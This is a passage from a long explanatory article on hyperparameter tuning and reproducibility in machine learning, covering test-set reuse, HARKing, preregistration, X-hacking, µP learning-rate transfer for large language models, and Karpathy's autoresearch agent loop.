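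*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites two findings that make it less likely that every model's score was inflated by the same large amount. Models designed before ImageNet existed, which nobody could have tuned on its test set, had a similar drop in score on the new images. A study of about a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, found little overfitting. The Kaggle study is a cleaner test because the organisers had held back data from the same source, so the new examples were no harder than the old ones.

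### Why the worst case seldom happens

Blum and Hardt suggest that researchers may protect a test set by ignoring small differences. In their scoring system, the Ladder, an entrant sees a new score only if it beats their previous best by a clear margin. Otherwise the system repeats the old score. This stops the majority-vote attack because most random guesses reveal nothing. The worst-case error then grows with the cube root of log(k)/n instead of the square root of k/n. Researchers who build only on clear improvements and forget everything else in effect follow the same rule. People tuning by hand often break it by keeping every gain of a tenth of a point.

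*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) offers another protection, a system called Thresholdout that adds random noise to its answers about the held-back data. Its mathematical guarantee holds however the researcher chooses the next question.

Real models also tend to make the same mistakes. Mania and colleagues compared 66 ImageNet models and found that two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of the images, compared with the 62% expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The 320 networks from a random hyperparameter search on CIFAR-10 were also much more alike than expected by chance. Similar models get similar amounts of luck from a given test set, so a search that tries many of them benefits less from luck.

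Even without this similarity, a large test set can be reused many times if nobody chooses models in response to earlier scores. Mania and colleagues calculate that ImageNet's 50,000 validation images are enough to score about 257,000 models chosen in advance, with a 95% chance that every score is within one point of the truth. Taking the similarity into account allows about four times as many. Their guarantee for models chosen in response to earlier scores is weaker, and depends on the similarity among all the models a researcher might have tried.

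The theory and the experiments are compatible because the bounds describe the most damage a researcher could do, while the replications measure what ordinary researchers did. Unlike the experiment by Fregonara and colleagues, the replications also provide some evidence about hand-tuning. People developed many of the published CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models while looking at scores from those same test sets, and the models' ranking still held in the replications.

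But these test sets are large, with 10,000 and 50,000 images, and both bounds shrink as n grows. A researcher tuning by hand on a few hundred examples has much less protection. Even with random search, Fregonara and colleagues found inflation of at most 0.18 points on CIFAR-10, with about 11,000 images per test set, but up to 2.8 points on RTE, with about 500 examples per test set.

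## What another researcher can reproduce

Suppose a paper introduces a new activation function for the digit classifier. After forty trials for each function, the network's test accuracy is 98.6% with the new one and 98.3% with ReLU. Another researcher could check this result in four ways:

1. Train the winning configuration again and see whether it scores 98.6%.
2. Repeat the search and see whether it leads to the same configuration.
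3. Tune both networks afresh and see whether the new function still beats ReLU.
4. Compare the two functions on other data, such as photographs of house numbers.

*Unreproducible Research is Reproducible* (Bouthillier, Laurent and Vincent, 2019) distinguishes three kinds of reproducibility. Methods reproducibility means the original code gives the same results. Results reproducibility means a new implementation gives statistically similar values, and inferential reproducibility means a different experiment leads to the same conclusion. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) instead classifies studies by whether they use the same data and the same analysis. Neither scheme separates rerunning a configuration from repeating the search that found it, although the difference matters a great deal when a person did the tuning.

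| Check | After hand-tuning | After random search | After Bayesian optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the winning configuration | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Repeat the search | No, but a reader can retrain the logged configurations | Yes | Yes, if the scores come out the same |
| Tune both methods afresh | Only with another person's judgement | Yes, with a new seed | Yes, with a new seed |
| Compare them on new data | Only with another person's judgement | Yes, with the same search space | Yes, with the same search space |

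Rerunning the best configuration found is equally easy in all three cases because it doesn't require repeating the search. The paper has to be published with the code, the data split, the seed, the software versions and the value of every hyperparameter, including those left at their defaults.

To repeat a random search, a reader also needs the distribution for each hyperparameter, the number of trials and the search's own seed. These fix all forty configurations before training begins. Bayesian optimization requires the surrogate model's settings as well, and its fifteenth configuration depends on the fourteen scores before it. If a different GPU changes one score slightly, the search may propose different configurations from then on. A reader with the full log can still check the search by giving the recorded scores to the same software and seeing whether it proposes the recorded configurations.

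A log of hand-tuning seldom includes the person's reasons, so other researchers can't tell from it what that person would have tried after a different score. They may be able to repeat the final result exactly, but they can't reproduce the search that led to it.

Many papers report hyperparameter values without explaining how they were chosen. *Machine Learning Reproducibility* (Pineau and Sinha, 2019) reports a survey of 50 papers from 2018 on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. Of these papers, 90% gave all the hyperparameters of the new method and 60% gave all those of the baselines, but only 20% explained how the values were chosen. At least 70% therefore gave the new method's values without describing the search.

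Claesen and De Moor (2015), in *Hyperparameter Search in Machine Learning*, write that both hand-tuning and grid search "leave much to be desired in terms of reproducibility". This seems unfair to grid search, since a published grid lists every trial. The criticism does apply to the habit Bengio described of running several grids and adjusting the ranges in between, if researchers report only the last grid.

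Publishing the seed lets another researcher repeat a run exactly, but it doesn't show that the ranking of models would hold with another seed. In 2019, Bouthillier and colleagues trained ten network architectures on six image datasets, with ten seeds each. The ranking often changed with the seed on easier datasets such as MNIST, and was steadier on CIFAR-100, which is harder. Tuning each architecture separately on each dataset didn't stop the ranking from changing with the seed.

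Good records alone can't show that an effect will appear on new data. If the new activation function helps on handwritten digits but not on house numbers, the claim that it improves digit recognition is too broad, even if every reported result is correct. A narrower claim, perhaps one limited to small greyscale images, would need its own test.

### Explanations written after the results

The activation-function paper would probably also explain why the new function works. Gencoglu and colleagues argue that graduate student descent makes such explanations unreliable. Their charge of HARKing has four premises:

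1. Researchers start from an existing model and modify it by trial and error, without a sound hypothesis.
2. When a change helps slightly, they continue in that direction until they reach a local optimum, which no small change improves and which is often good enough to publish.
3. They then invent an explanation and present it as the idea behind the experiment.
4. They don't report the changes that failed.

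If all four are true, the experiment never tested the explanation, and readers have no way of knowing this.

Unreported failures matter because some useless changes will look helpful by chance, and without the failures readers can't tell how many changes were tried. Suppose each useless change has a 5% chance of appearing to improve the score. A researcher who predicts that one change will help, and tests only that one, has a 5% chance of a false success if the change is useless, while someone who tries twenty useless changes has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one.

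Kannengießer's interviewees said they formed hypotheses when tuning by hand, so the claim that researchers have no hypothesis is too sweeping. Stopping at a local optimum means only that a better configuration may exist, which doesn't make it a fault.

The charge therefore rests on the invented explanations and the missing failures. Both are plausible, but Gencoglu and colleagues offer little direct evidence of how common they are in machine learning. Their evidence that journals prefer positive results comes from other fields, such as clinical research. They don't count papers whose explanations came after the results, which would be hard to do without access to a lab's records. They also treat the drop in accuracy that Recht's team found on new CIFAR-10 images as a sign that researchers tune on test sets, although the newer models in that study lost less accuracy than the older ones.

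HARKing also damages a paper's explanation more than its score. If nobody used the test set during tuning, 98.6% is an equally good estimate of accuracy whether the hypothesis came before or after the experiment. But readers rely on the explanation to judge where else the method should work.

Researchers can reproduce a result even when the original explanation for it is wrong. A likely example is batch normalization, a technique that rescales the values passing between a network's layers. Its inventors said in 2015 that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift", roughly the change in each layer's inputs during training. According to Bouthillier and colleagues, later work confirmed that the technique helps large networks but found in 2018 that this explanation was probably wrong. In the meantime, other researchers had built several more normalization methods without a good understanding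 of why the original worked. Nobody has shown that the inventors came up with their explanation after seeing the results, so this is not necessarily a case of HARKing.

Bouthillier and colleagues use the case to defend exploratory research, which looks for new observations. They distinguish it from what they call empirical research, which tests a hypothesis. They think a field needs both, because too much exploration risks building on results that later fail to hold up, and too much testing slows discovery. In their view, deep learning had too little empirical research in 2019.

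This is a good answer to the complaint about trial and error if authors label their exploratory work as exploratory. The label also means they don't have to pretend that the hypothesis came first. Readers still can't learn from it how many changes failed, so an exploratory paper also needs to give the number of trials. Authors have little reason to use the label, though, if they expect reviewers to prefer a confident explanation.

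### Reviewing papers before the results exist

Gencoglu and colleagues propose to change that incentive through results-blind review. Authors would submit a hypothesis and experimental design, and reviewers would suggest improvements to the methods. The authors would run the experiments only after the paper was accepted, and the journal would publish it whatever the results. Gencoglu and colleagues concede that this couldn't work for every paper, mostly because there are too few good reviewers.

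The proposal would suit automated search better than hand-tuning. For the activation-function paper, the researchers could commit to forty random trials per function from a stated search space, and a reviewer could object that the range of learning rates favours the new function. Someone tuning by hand can commit to a number of trials but can't describe in advance the decisions that depend on the results.

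Preregistration means recording the plan for a study before running it. Results-blind review is a strict form of preregistration, and psychology journals that use it call the papers registered reports. In the looser form, researchers only deposit a time-stamped plan, which nobody has to approve. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that debates about preregistration often don't make clear which form people mean.

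Machine learning researchers tried the strict form of pre-registration at two NeurIPS workshops. Albanie, Henriques and colleagues explain in *The pre-registration workshop* that authors submitted a paper without results and had to persuade reviewers through theory or earlier evidence. The 2020 proceedings, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* (2020), contain 23 papers besides the preface. dblp's bibliography entry for the following year, *2nd Pre-Registration Workshop @ NeurIPS 2021, Virtual* (2021), lists three. Its overall index, *NIPS Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, lists no later editions. The organisers had reported requests to repeat the first workshop, and it isn't clear why the number of published papers fell.

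Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023), in *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, designed a lighter version of preregistration that doesn't need reviewers. Before training, researchers fill in one part of a form with their question, data, metric and baselines. They fill in another part before using the test set. Machine learning researchers tried the form on a practice problem, and Hofman and colleagues think several of them might have produced biased estimates without it. But the form doesn't require researchers to publish disappointing results.

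Preregistration is still rare in machine learning research, and *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI research venues don't require it. Software engineering has gone further. The software maintenance conference ICSME accepts registered reports, and its *Call for Registrations* (2026) lists preventing HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known) as one of their goals.

Following a plan also takes discipline. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) reports a negative result from a preregistered attempt to shrink language models. The project had a program to enforce its preregistration rules, but according to the paper, nobody had connected it and there is no evidence it ever ran.

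### Searching for a convenient explanation

Automated search can lead to a form of HARKing. Gencoglu and colleagues warn that it can produce complicated models whose designers don't test which parts matter, which makes it easy to invent explanations. Researchers can also use a search to look directly for a particular explanation, which Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025), in *X-Hacking*, call explanation hacking, or X-hacking.

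SHAP values divide a model's prediction among its inputs. If a model puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 70%, compared with an average of 40%, SHAP might credit 20 of the extra points to age and 10 to height. But many models can be about equally accurate and have different SHAP values. A company that wants to show that its decisions don't depend on age could train hundreds of models and publish an accurate one in which age hardly matters.

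Sharma and colleagues used 23 public datasets to test how easily hyperparameter search can change which inputs appear most important. For each dataset, they trained a standard model with default settings and found its most important input. They then ran ordinary automated search for an hour and looked for more accurate models in which that input was no longer among the top three. They found none on about a third of the datasets. On a similar share, almost every more accurate model met this condition. In the heart disease data, they also found accurate models that reversed the apparent effect of height.

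In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues set the search to maximise accuracy while minimising the importance of a chosen input. This found a suitable model within an hour on 15 of the 23 datasets, and in less than six minutes on 14 of those. They also ran longer searches, of twelve hours each, on the top four inputs of each dataset, 92 in all. Where Bayesian optimization did better than random search, it matched random search's best result about three hours sooner on average. Where random search did better, it was ahead by about 55 minutes. They summarise this as a threefold speedup, which is rather loose. For 20 of the 92 inputs, neither method found an acceptable model.

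The trick works when inputs overlap. If a dataset records height in both centimetres and inches, a model can use either column without losing accuracy. Leaving out an important input does reduce accuracy when every input carries separate information.

Publishing the winning configuration does not protect against X-hacking, because anyone who reruns it will get the same misleading explanation. A full log of the search would include the other models. Without one, a reviewer with the data could run a separate search and check whether the published explanation is unusual among accurate models, though the result would depend on the reviewer's search space. Sharma and colleagues present no evidence of X-hacking in a real paper. They also set a lenient standard for an acceptable model, which only had to beat an untuned one.

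### Preprocessing as unrecorded tuning

Even a careful log of the search may leave out choices that the researcher didn't think of as tuning, such as how to fill in missing values or whether to remove outliers before training. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* that these data preparation choices are hyperparameters too. Researchers who try several options and keep the one with the best score are tuning by hand, often without realising it.

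Trying several preprocessing methods can make the tuning budget much larger than it looks. Suppose a researcher tries three ways of filling in missing values, two ways of scaling the inputs and two rules for outliers, and runs a forty-trial search for each combination. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 40 = 480 trials. Luck inflates the best score from 480 trials more than the best score from forty, but the paper may report only the last forty.

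Sauer and colleagues say that such informal experiments appear fairly common, citing earlier papers on good practice, but they don't give a count. They also suggest that researchers leave preprocessing out of automated searches because adding it often takes advanced programming, and because many people who apply machine learning in other fields don't know it is possible.

How a researcher defines the task can also be a hidden choice. Hofman and colleagues describe a study that predicted how often people would share a social media post. A model that predicted only whether a post would get at least ten shares was almost 100% accurate, mainly because very few posts get that many. A model that predicted the actual number explained about 35% of the variation. A researcher who tried both might forget about the second model and publish only the first result.

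Without preprocessing details, a reader may not be able to rerun even the final configuration. MNIST stores each pixel as a number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 before training. If the paper doesn't mention this, a reader might train on the raw values, which are 255 times larger, and the published learning rate may not work.

### Which papers people manage to reproduce

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, measured how often a reader could rebuild a method from the paper alone. Over six years, Raff had tried to implement methods from 255 papers without looking at the authors' code. An attempt succeeded if it confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims, with some allowance for small differences. Of the 255, 162 succeeded, or 63.5%. Raff then compared 26 features of the papers with the outcomes:

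| Feature | Relation to success |
|---|---|
| Readability | Strongest of all; every paper that needed only one reading succeeded |
| Authors' replies to questions | 22 of 26 succeeded with a reply, 1 of 24 without |
| Hyperparameters specified | More successes |
| Need for a computing cluster | No successes |
| Authors released code | No significant relation |
| Year of publication | No significant relation |

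The result for hyperparameters supports publishing them, but it doesn't show which details help, because Raff counted a paper as specifying its hyperparameters if it gave either the final values or the search method with its ranges. Raff deliberately avoided the original code, so the study shows only that papers with code weren't noticeably easier to rebuild without using that code. Having the code still helps someone who wants to rerun the exact configuration.

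The main weakness is that one person made all the attempts, mostly on topics of personal interest. The readability score is also partly circular, because Raff based it on the number of readings needed to write a full implementation, and a paper that is hard to implement will need more readings. Replies from authors may have encouraged Raff to keep trying. With 26 features and a 5% significance level, one or two would look significant by chance. Chance is an unlikely explanation for most of the ten significant results, but it might explain two weaker ones, which linked success to more tables and fewer equations per page.

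Conferences have used checklists to try to make results easier to reproduce. The *Reproducibility Checklist* (2021) from NAACL, a language processing conference, covers the code, the computing equipment, the average running time and the validation score corresponding to each test score. NeurIPS's *Paper Checklist* includes an item on whether readers can reproduce the experimental results. The NeurIPS (2026) template excludes the checklist from the page limit, which may help, because the papers Raff found hardest to read were also several pages shorter than the rest.

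A checklist works only if someone checks the answers. Pineau and Sinha report that at NeurIPS in 2019, reviewers called the checklist answers useful in 34% of responses. In 5,298 reviews, reviewers noted that code was available, but they looked at it in only 2,255. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers also ask how many configurations the authors tested, which would reveal more about tuning than a list of final values. NeurIPS has since given people a reason to check published work by making a long-running challenge to reproduce papers an official track of its 2026 conference, according to its *MLRC 2026* (2026).

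The fullest recent advice comes from COSEAL, a network of researchers who study how to choose and configure algorithms. Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research*, collected its guidelines in December 2025. Several bear directly on tuning:

- Decide at the start whether the project is exploratory or tests a hypothesis. "Our method is better" is too vague to test, so authors should say where, how and why it works.
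- Tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method, and document the search space, the budget and the search algorithm.
- Prefer automated search to hand-tuning, even though it can be costly.
- Keep hardware and software the same across runs, but vary seeds and other sources of chance as much as the budget allows.
- Record everything that might matter later, including predictions and computing time, so that nobody has to repeat an experiment to measure one more thing.

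Eimer and colleagues present these as guidelines that researchers may break for good reasons, and they don't measure whether papers that follow them are easier to reproduce. One of their least demanding suggestions is to have a co-author rerun a small version of the experiment before the full one. For the activation-function paper, a co-author could even repeat both forty-trial searches, which would take less than three hours at two minutes per trial. The authors would then learn before publication whether the lead of 0.3 points holds with a new seed.

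## Tuning models that can be trained only once

All the tuning methods described so far involve training the same model many times, but for the largest language models, one run can take most of a project's computing budget. *Let's Scale Step by Step* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how the South Korean company Kakao chose the learning rate for a model with 155 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). That run took about 98 times as much computation as the five runs Kakao used to choose the learning rate. A random search with forty trials at full size would have required forty such runs.

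When a model can be trained only once, stopping weak runs early doesn't save enough compute to make a search possible. Successive halving with 81 configurations still uses as much compute as four or five full runs, and it can select the wrong learning rate, because the best rate for a short run is usually too high for a long one. Hand-tuning also takes too much compute. Someone who learns from a finished run that the learning rate was too low has no compute left to try a higher one.

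Researchers therefore change the settings during the run, tune a smaller model and convert its settings, or predict good settings with a formula fitted to many small runs. But experiments during development sometimes take ten times as much computation as training the final model, according to Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. Kakao's much lower figure counts only the runs that produced the learning rate.

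### Lowering the learning rate during the run

The best-documented case of people tuning a large model as it trained is OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Meta trained it on 992 GPUs over about two months. The team also published its logbook, which runs to 114 pages according to a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*. They took most of their hyperparameters from GPT-3, and planned to raise the learning rate over the first 2,000 steps and then lower it gradually to a tenth of its peak.

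The loss diverged several times. Each time, the team returned to an earlier checkpoint, lowered the learning rate and resumed training. They chose restart points after which the values in the network's last layer shrank instead of growing without limit. Early in the run, they also lowered the cap on gradient size from 1.0 to 0.3. They tried replacing AdamW with plain SGD, but progress stalled and they switched back. The logbook also lists at least 35 manual restarts for hardware failures rather than tuning.

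OPT-175B's training diverged at the old learning rate and recovered when the team restarted from an earlier point in the run with a lower one. Lowering the rate probably helped, although the team sometimes changed other things at the same time. Nobody trained a second OPT-175B with a lower rate from the start, so it's unknown whether that would have produced a better model.

Lowering the learning rate doesn't always work. *Memory³* (2024), which trained another language model, also restarted with a smaller learning rate after each severe divergence, but ended that stage of training when this stopped helping after about 3.1 trillion tokens. The next stage was planned for 4 trillion tokens and broke down after 120 billion.

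### Why the best learning rate depends on width

Meta also trained smaller versions of OPT. The smallest was 768 units wide and had a peak learning rate of 0.0006, while OPT-175B was 12,288 units wide and had a planned peak of 0.00012. Larger models usually need lower rates, partly because a training step of the same size has more effect in a wider network.

Consider one hidden unit with n inputs, each of size about 1. Before training, its weights are random, so positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, and their sum grows only as √n. Standard initialization makes each weight about 1/√n in size, which keeps the sum near 1 at any width. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way. Adam moves each weight by about η in the direction that lowers the loss, and these changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add up. One step can therefore change the sum by about

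η × n

With η = 0.001, this is 0.26 for a network 256 units wide and 4.1 for one 4,096 units wide.

In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) widened a small CIFAR-10 network from 256 to 8,192 units and found that the best learning rate shifted by roughly a factor of ten. The best rate for the narrowest network gave very bad results in the widest one.

Their remedy is the maximal update parametrization, or µP, a set of rules for changing the starting weights and learning rates as a network gets wider. For hidden layers trained with Adam, the rule is

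η = η_base × (n_base / n)

where η_base is the best rate for a narrow network of width n_base. Going from 256 to 4,096 units multiplies the width by 16, so the hidden layers' learning rate falls to a sixteenth:

| Weights | Learning rate at width 256 | Learning rate at width 4,096 | Size of the starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.001 | 0.001 | Unchanged |
| Hidden | 0.001 | 0.0000625 | Divided by 4, as in standard initialization |
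| Output | 0.001 | 0.0000625 | Divided by 16, instead of the standard 4 |

Dividing the whole network's learning rate by 16 would leave the wide model barely learning its input weights. In a language model, these include the numbers that represent each word, and one step at a given learning rate changes them by about the same amount at any width. This is why µP can also make a wide network better than a standard one whose single learning rate is well tuned.

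### Copying settings from a small model

To use µP for tuning, a researcher builds a narrow version of the large model, tunes it in any of the usual ways, adjusts the settings by the rules above and uses them in the large model. Yang, Hu and colleagues call this µTransfer.

Their most careful test was on a translation model with 40 million weights. They compared tuning it directly, with five random trials at full size, to using µTransfer from 64 trials on a model of 4 million weights, which took the same total computation. They repeated each search 25 times and measured translation quality by BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. The median search reached 35.33 with µTransfer and 35.00 with direct tuning. The gap was wider at the 25th percentile, where µTransfer reached 35.27 and direct tuning reached 33.62. The software's default settings scored 35.40, above both medians, presumably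 because somebody had already tuned them heavily. When the researchers copied the small model's settings without µP, training diverged.

They then tried larger language models:

| Large model | Small model | Tuning cost | Loss with published settings | Loss with µTransfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 350 million weights | 13 million weights | About one training run of BERT-large | 1.731 | 1.683 |
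| GPT-3, 6.7 billion weights | 40 million weights | 7% of the full training run | 2.03 | 1.98 |

For BERT they tried 256 configurations of the small model, and the same search also supplied settings for a mid-sized version.

The GPT-3 result is less secure. The researchers retrained the original model as a baseline, but later found that the baseline used a different attention mechanism from the µTransfer model. They had also trained the µTransfer model with more precise arithmetic after it kept diverging. They admit both problems and say they lacked the resources to rerun the baseline at the higher precision. Either difference could explain part of the improvement, so the experiment shows that the transferred settings worked at 6.7 billion weights but not how much they helped.

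*Tensor Programs V* also reports that dropout and weight decay don't transfer well from small models to large ones, because the right amount depends on the quantity of data as well as the size of the model. The best scale for the starting weights was steady across widths but not across depths.

### Where transfer holds and where it fails

According to *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer* (Kosson, Welborn and colleagues, 2025), many developers with published recipes have since used versions of µP. But besides being wider, large models usually have more layers than their small versions, train on more data and process larger batches.

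Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, found at Apple that the best learning rate changes with both batch size and training length unless researchers correct for them. If the batch grows by a factor b and the total data by a factor d, their correction is

η = η_base × √(b / d)

Training on four times as much data with the same batch size therefore halves the learning rate. With this rule and others for width and depth, they scaled settings from a model with 50 million weights to a run that used about 600 times as much computation.

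Transferring hyperparameters to deeper models is harder than transferring them to wider ones. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) tested two extensions of µP to deeper networks with a version of Muon, and only one kept the best learning rate roughly constant as layers were added. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) tuned a small image model on CIFAR and transferred the learning rate to ImageNet. It worked well for wider models of the same depth but not for a much deeper one, which is consistent with the original µP theory because that theory covers only width.

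Even where transfer works, the usual explanation may be wrong. Kosson and colleagues trained language models with up to a billion weights and measured how strongly the weight changes lined up with the inputs. The pattern that µP assumes held only briefly at the start of training. After that, weight decay was mostly responsible for the transfer.

At each step, AdamW multiplies the weights by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay setting. Over a long run, the weights settle at a size where this shrinkage balances their growth, and each step then changes them by a fraction proportional to √(ηλ). Suppose µP divides η by 16 for a wider network. That fraction then falls to a quarter of its previous value, unless the researcher also multiplies λ by 16 to keep ηλ constant. Under µP theory, the fraction should be smaller in the wider network, but the learning rate transferred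 well only when the fraction stayed the same.

On this account, µP mainly keeps the early steps of wide networks small, much like a longer warmup (the initial period when the learning rate rises). Kosson and colleagues largely replaced it with a stronger warmup. Their result leaves µP usable as a recipe, provided people also adjust weight decay, but weakens the case for trusting it at untested sizes.

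Tuning is further complicated by mixtures of experts, a newer architecture now used in many large language models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks. Kim and colleagues found that the best learning rate carried over when they made such a model eight times as wide and added experts in proportion. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026) got worse results from µTransfer than from a fitted formula in mixtures with 4 and 12 billion weights. After its final stage of training, the smaller model scored 42.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge test, with µTransfer and 43.5% with the formula.

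Zhou and colleagues think µP may be less necessary now because modern networks normalize some of the values inside their attention layers. In their standard models, these values didn't grow out of control as the models got wider. When they removed the normalization, the problem µP was designed to fix came back.

### Formulas fitted to thousands of runs

The alternative is to fit a formula to the best settings of many small models, as Wen and colleagues did in their optimizer benchmark. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained 3,700 language models for this purpose, using nearly a million GPU-hours. For a model with N weights, leaving out those that represent words, and D tokens of training data, their formulas are

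η = 1.79 × N^−0.713 × D^0.307

B = 0.58 × D^0.571

where η is the peak learning rate and B is the batch size in tokens. For a billion weights and 100 billion tokens, they give a learning rate of 0.0016 and a batch of 1.1 million tokens. The researchers kept this case out of the fit and tested it by training 120 models with different learning rates and batch sizes. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the best one found. Settings from older formulas were between 0.37% and 0.95% away, although those formulas came from research with other training schedules.

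For OPT-175B trained on 300 billion tokens, the formulas give a batch of 2.1 million tokens, close to the 2 million Meta used, and a learning rate of 0.00006, half the planned peak. Meta's team did have to lower the learning rate, so at least the direction matches. But the formulas were fitted to models with no more than about a billion weights, so applying them to OPT-175B extrapolates by a factor of about 175, and the agreement may be a coincidence.

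Zhou and colleagues fitted another formula, in which the best learning rate is proportional to N^−0.22 × D^−0.35. Doubling the data lowers their rate by 22% but raises the rate in *Predictable Scale* by 24%. Batch size explains part of the difference. Zhou and colleagues fixed it at 4 million tokens, whereas Li and Zheng's team let it grow with the data, and larger batches allow higher learning rates. If the square-root rule from Apple is right, holding the batch fixed would leave the *Predictable Scale* rate almost flat as data increased, but it still wouldn't fall. The two groups also used different schedules and mostly different kinds of network. Someone who borrows a formula therefore also has to copy the set-up it was fitted on.

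There is more agreement on batch size. *Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) also found that the best batch size depends on the amount of data, not model size.

Fitted formulas can fail outside the range of their data. Li, Zheng and colleagues reported that theirs worked for mixtures of experts regardless of how many experts were active. But *Hyperparameter Scaling Laws Across MoE Sparsity* (2026) tested a model in which only 1 in 64 experts was active, and found that its best learning rate and batch size differed from those of an ordinary network with the same data and the same number of active weights. The best learning rate may not follow a simple power law either. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) predicted it more accurately by extrapolating from small to large amounts of data than from small to large models. The error in the predicted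 rate was equivalent to needing 2% more training, and finding the rate took less than a fifth of the computation of a search at full size.

Kim and colleagues at Kakao combined the two approaches, using µP to handle width and a fitted line to handle data. They trained a model with 10.8 billion weights at five learning rates for about 500 billion tokens each and estimated the best rate at regular intervals. Extending the line to 10 trillion tokens gave a predicted rate of 0.000385. The line fitted the estimates well, with an R² of 0.95, but the estimates all came from the same five runs and covered only 255 to 502 billion tokens, about a twentieth of the 10 trillion at the upper end.

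### Comparing methods with one run each

Kakao's full run had no sudden jumps in loss and the model did well on standard tests, so 0.000385 was a workable learning rate. No one knows whether 0.0003 or 0.0005 would have been better, and Kim and colleagues acknowledge that checking at full size would take too much compute.

This may not matter much to someone who only wants a good model. Li, Zheng and colleagues found that the loss is nearly flat around the best settings, so slightly wrong settings raise it only a little. It matters more when researchers compare two methods, because the differences between good methods are also small. An error of 0.95%, like that of the worst older formula, is 0.019 on a loss of 2, which is almost half of the 0.04 by which Muon with Hyperball beat AdamW at 8 billion weights.

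A comparison at full size usually has one run per method, so it gives no estimate of how much the result would vary with the seed. It is also fair only if small-scale tuning carries over equally well for both methods. Suppose two optimizers are equally good when fully tuned, and a researcher tunes both on a small model and copies their learning rates to a large one. If the copied rate is right for the first optimizer but double the best value for the second, the first will perform better.

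The same uncertainty affects gains that shrink as models grow. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned separate settings for different parts of a network. To match the result, ordinary tuning needed 2.3 times as much training in their small model but only 1.32 times as much in the large one. They don't know whether separate settings help less in large models or whether the settings transferred imperfectly. Optimizer speedups that shrink with scale raise the same question.

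Researchers can test the assumption on a model small enough to tune directly but larger than the ones they tuned before. If the copied or predicted learning rate is close to the best one for both methods, the comparison at full size becomes more credible. If it is close for only one method, the full-size comparison is likely to favour that method.

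## Language-model agents as tuners

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model writes code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next. Its tuning is hard to classify as either hand-tuning or automated search. Like a person tuning by hand, the agent picks each trial by judgement, using what it has learned about similar models, and it may not have a fixed search space. But like an automated search, it can run for days unattended, start again with no memory of its last search, and leave a log of every trial.

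### The autoresearch loop

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released autoresearch, a program that has an agent improve the training of a small language model. A person first writes instructions in a plain text file. According to the notes in *karpathy/autoresearch*, this file reads "like a brief to a graduate student". The agent then repeats a cycle, which *Autoresearch*, an online guide to the code, sets out in detail:

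1. Think of a change, such as a network ten layers deep, and edit the training code.
2. Save the new version with a short description in git, a program that stores successive versions of code.
3. Train the model for five minutes and read its validation score.
4. Keep the new version if the score improved, or restore the old one if it didn't, and record the outcome in a table.

The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The method resembles Bengio's coordinate descent, except that a step can either change a number or rewrite the optimizer.

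*Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab*, from Garry's List, praises the five-minute training limit because it puts every change on the same terms. But the limit also rewards faster code, because a version that processes more text in five minutes can score better even if the model learns no more from each word.

*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Karpathy left an agent running for two days, and it ran about 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut the training time of a larger model by 11%. Critics replied that Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, the field of automated search. Karpathy called earlier neural architecture search "totally useless by comparison", since an agent can write any code and look things up on the internet.

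### Twenty changes out of 700

The loop trains each version once and keeps it if the score is better, so it can easily keep a change that was merely lucky. Suppose none of the 700 changes had any effect. The scores would then be independent draws from one distribution, and the nth score would be the best so far with probability 1/n. Counting the original code as the first score, the expected number of changes kept is

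1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

Real improvements lead the agent to keep more changes that scored better only by luck, because after each large gain it compares new scores with a single fresh result. If three large improvements were spread evenly over the run, they would divide it into four stretches of about 175 trials, with 4.7 lucky changes in each. The agent would keep about 22 changes, only three of which had a real effect.

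This calculation about luck doesn't show that most of Karpathy's 20 changes were useless. Many of the 700 changes probably made the model worse, which leaves fewer chances for a lucky score. But the number of changes kept is weak evidence that they worked. The 11% speedup on a larger model is better evidence, since a change that helped with only one seed would be unlikely to help there, but it doesn't show which of the 20 mattered. To find out, Karpathy could remove each change in turn and train the small model eight times without it, which would take 20 × 8 × 5 minutes, or about 13 hours.

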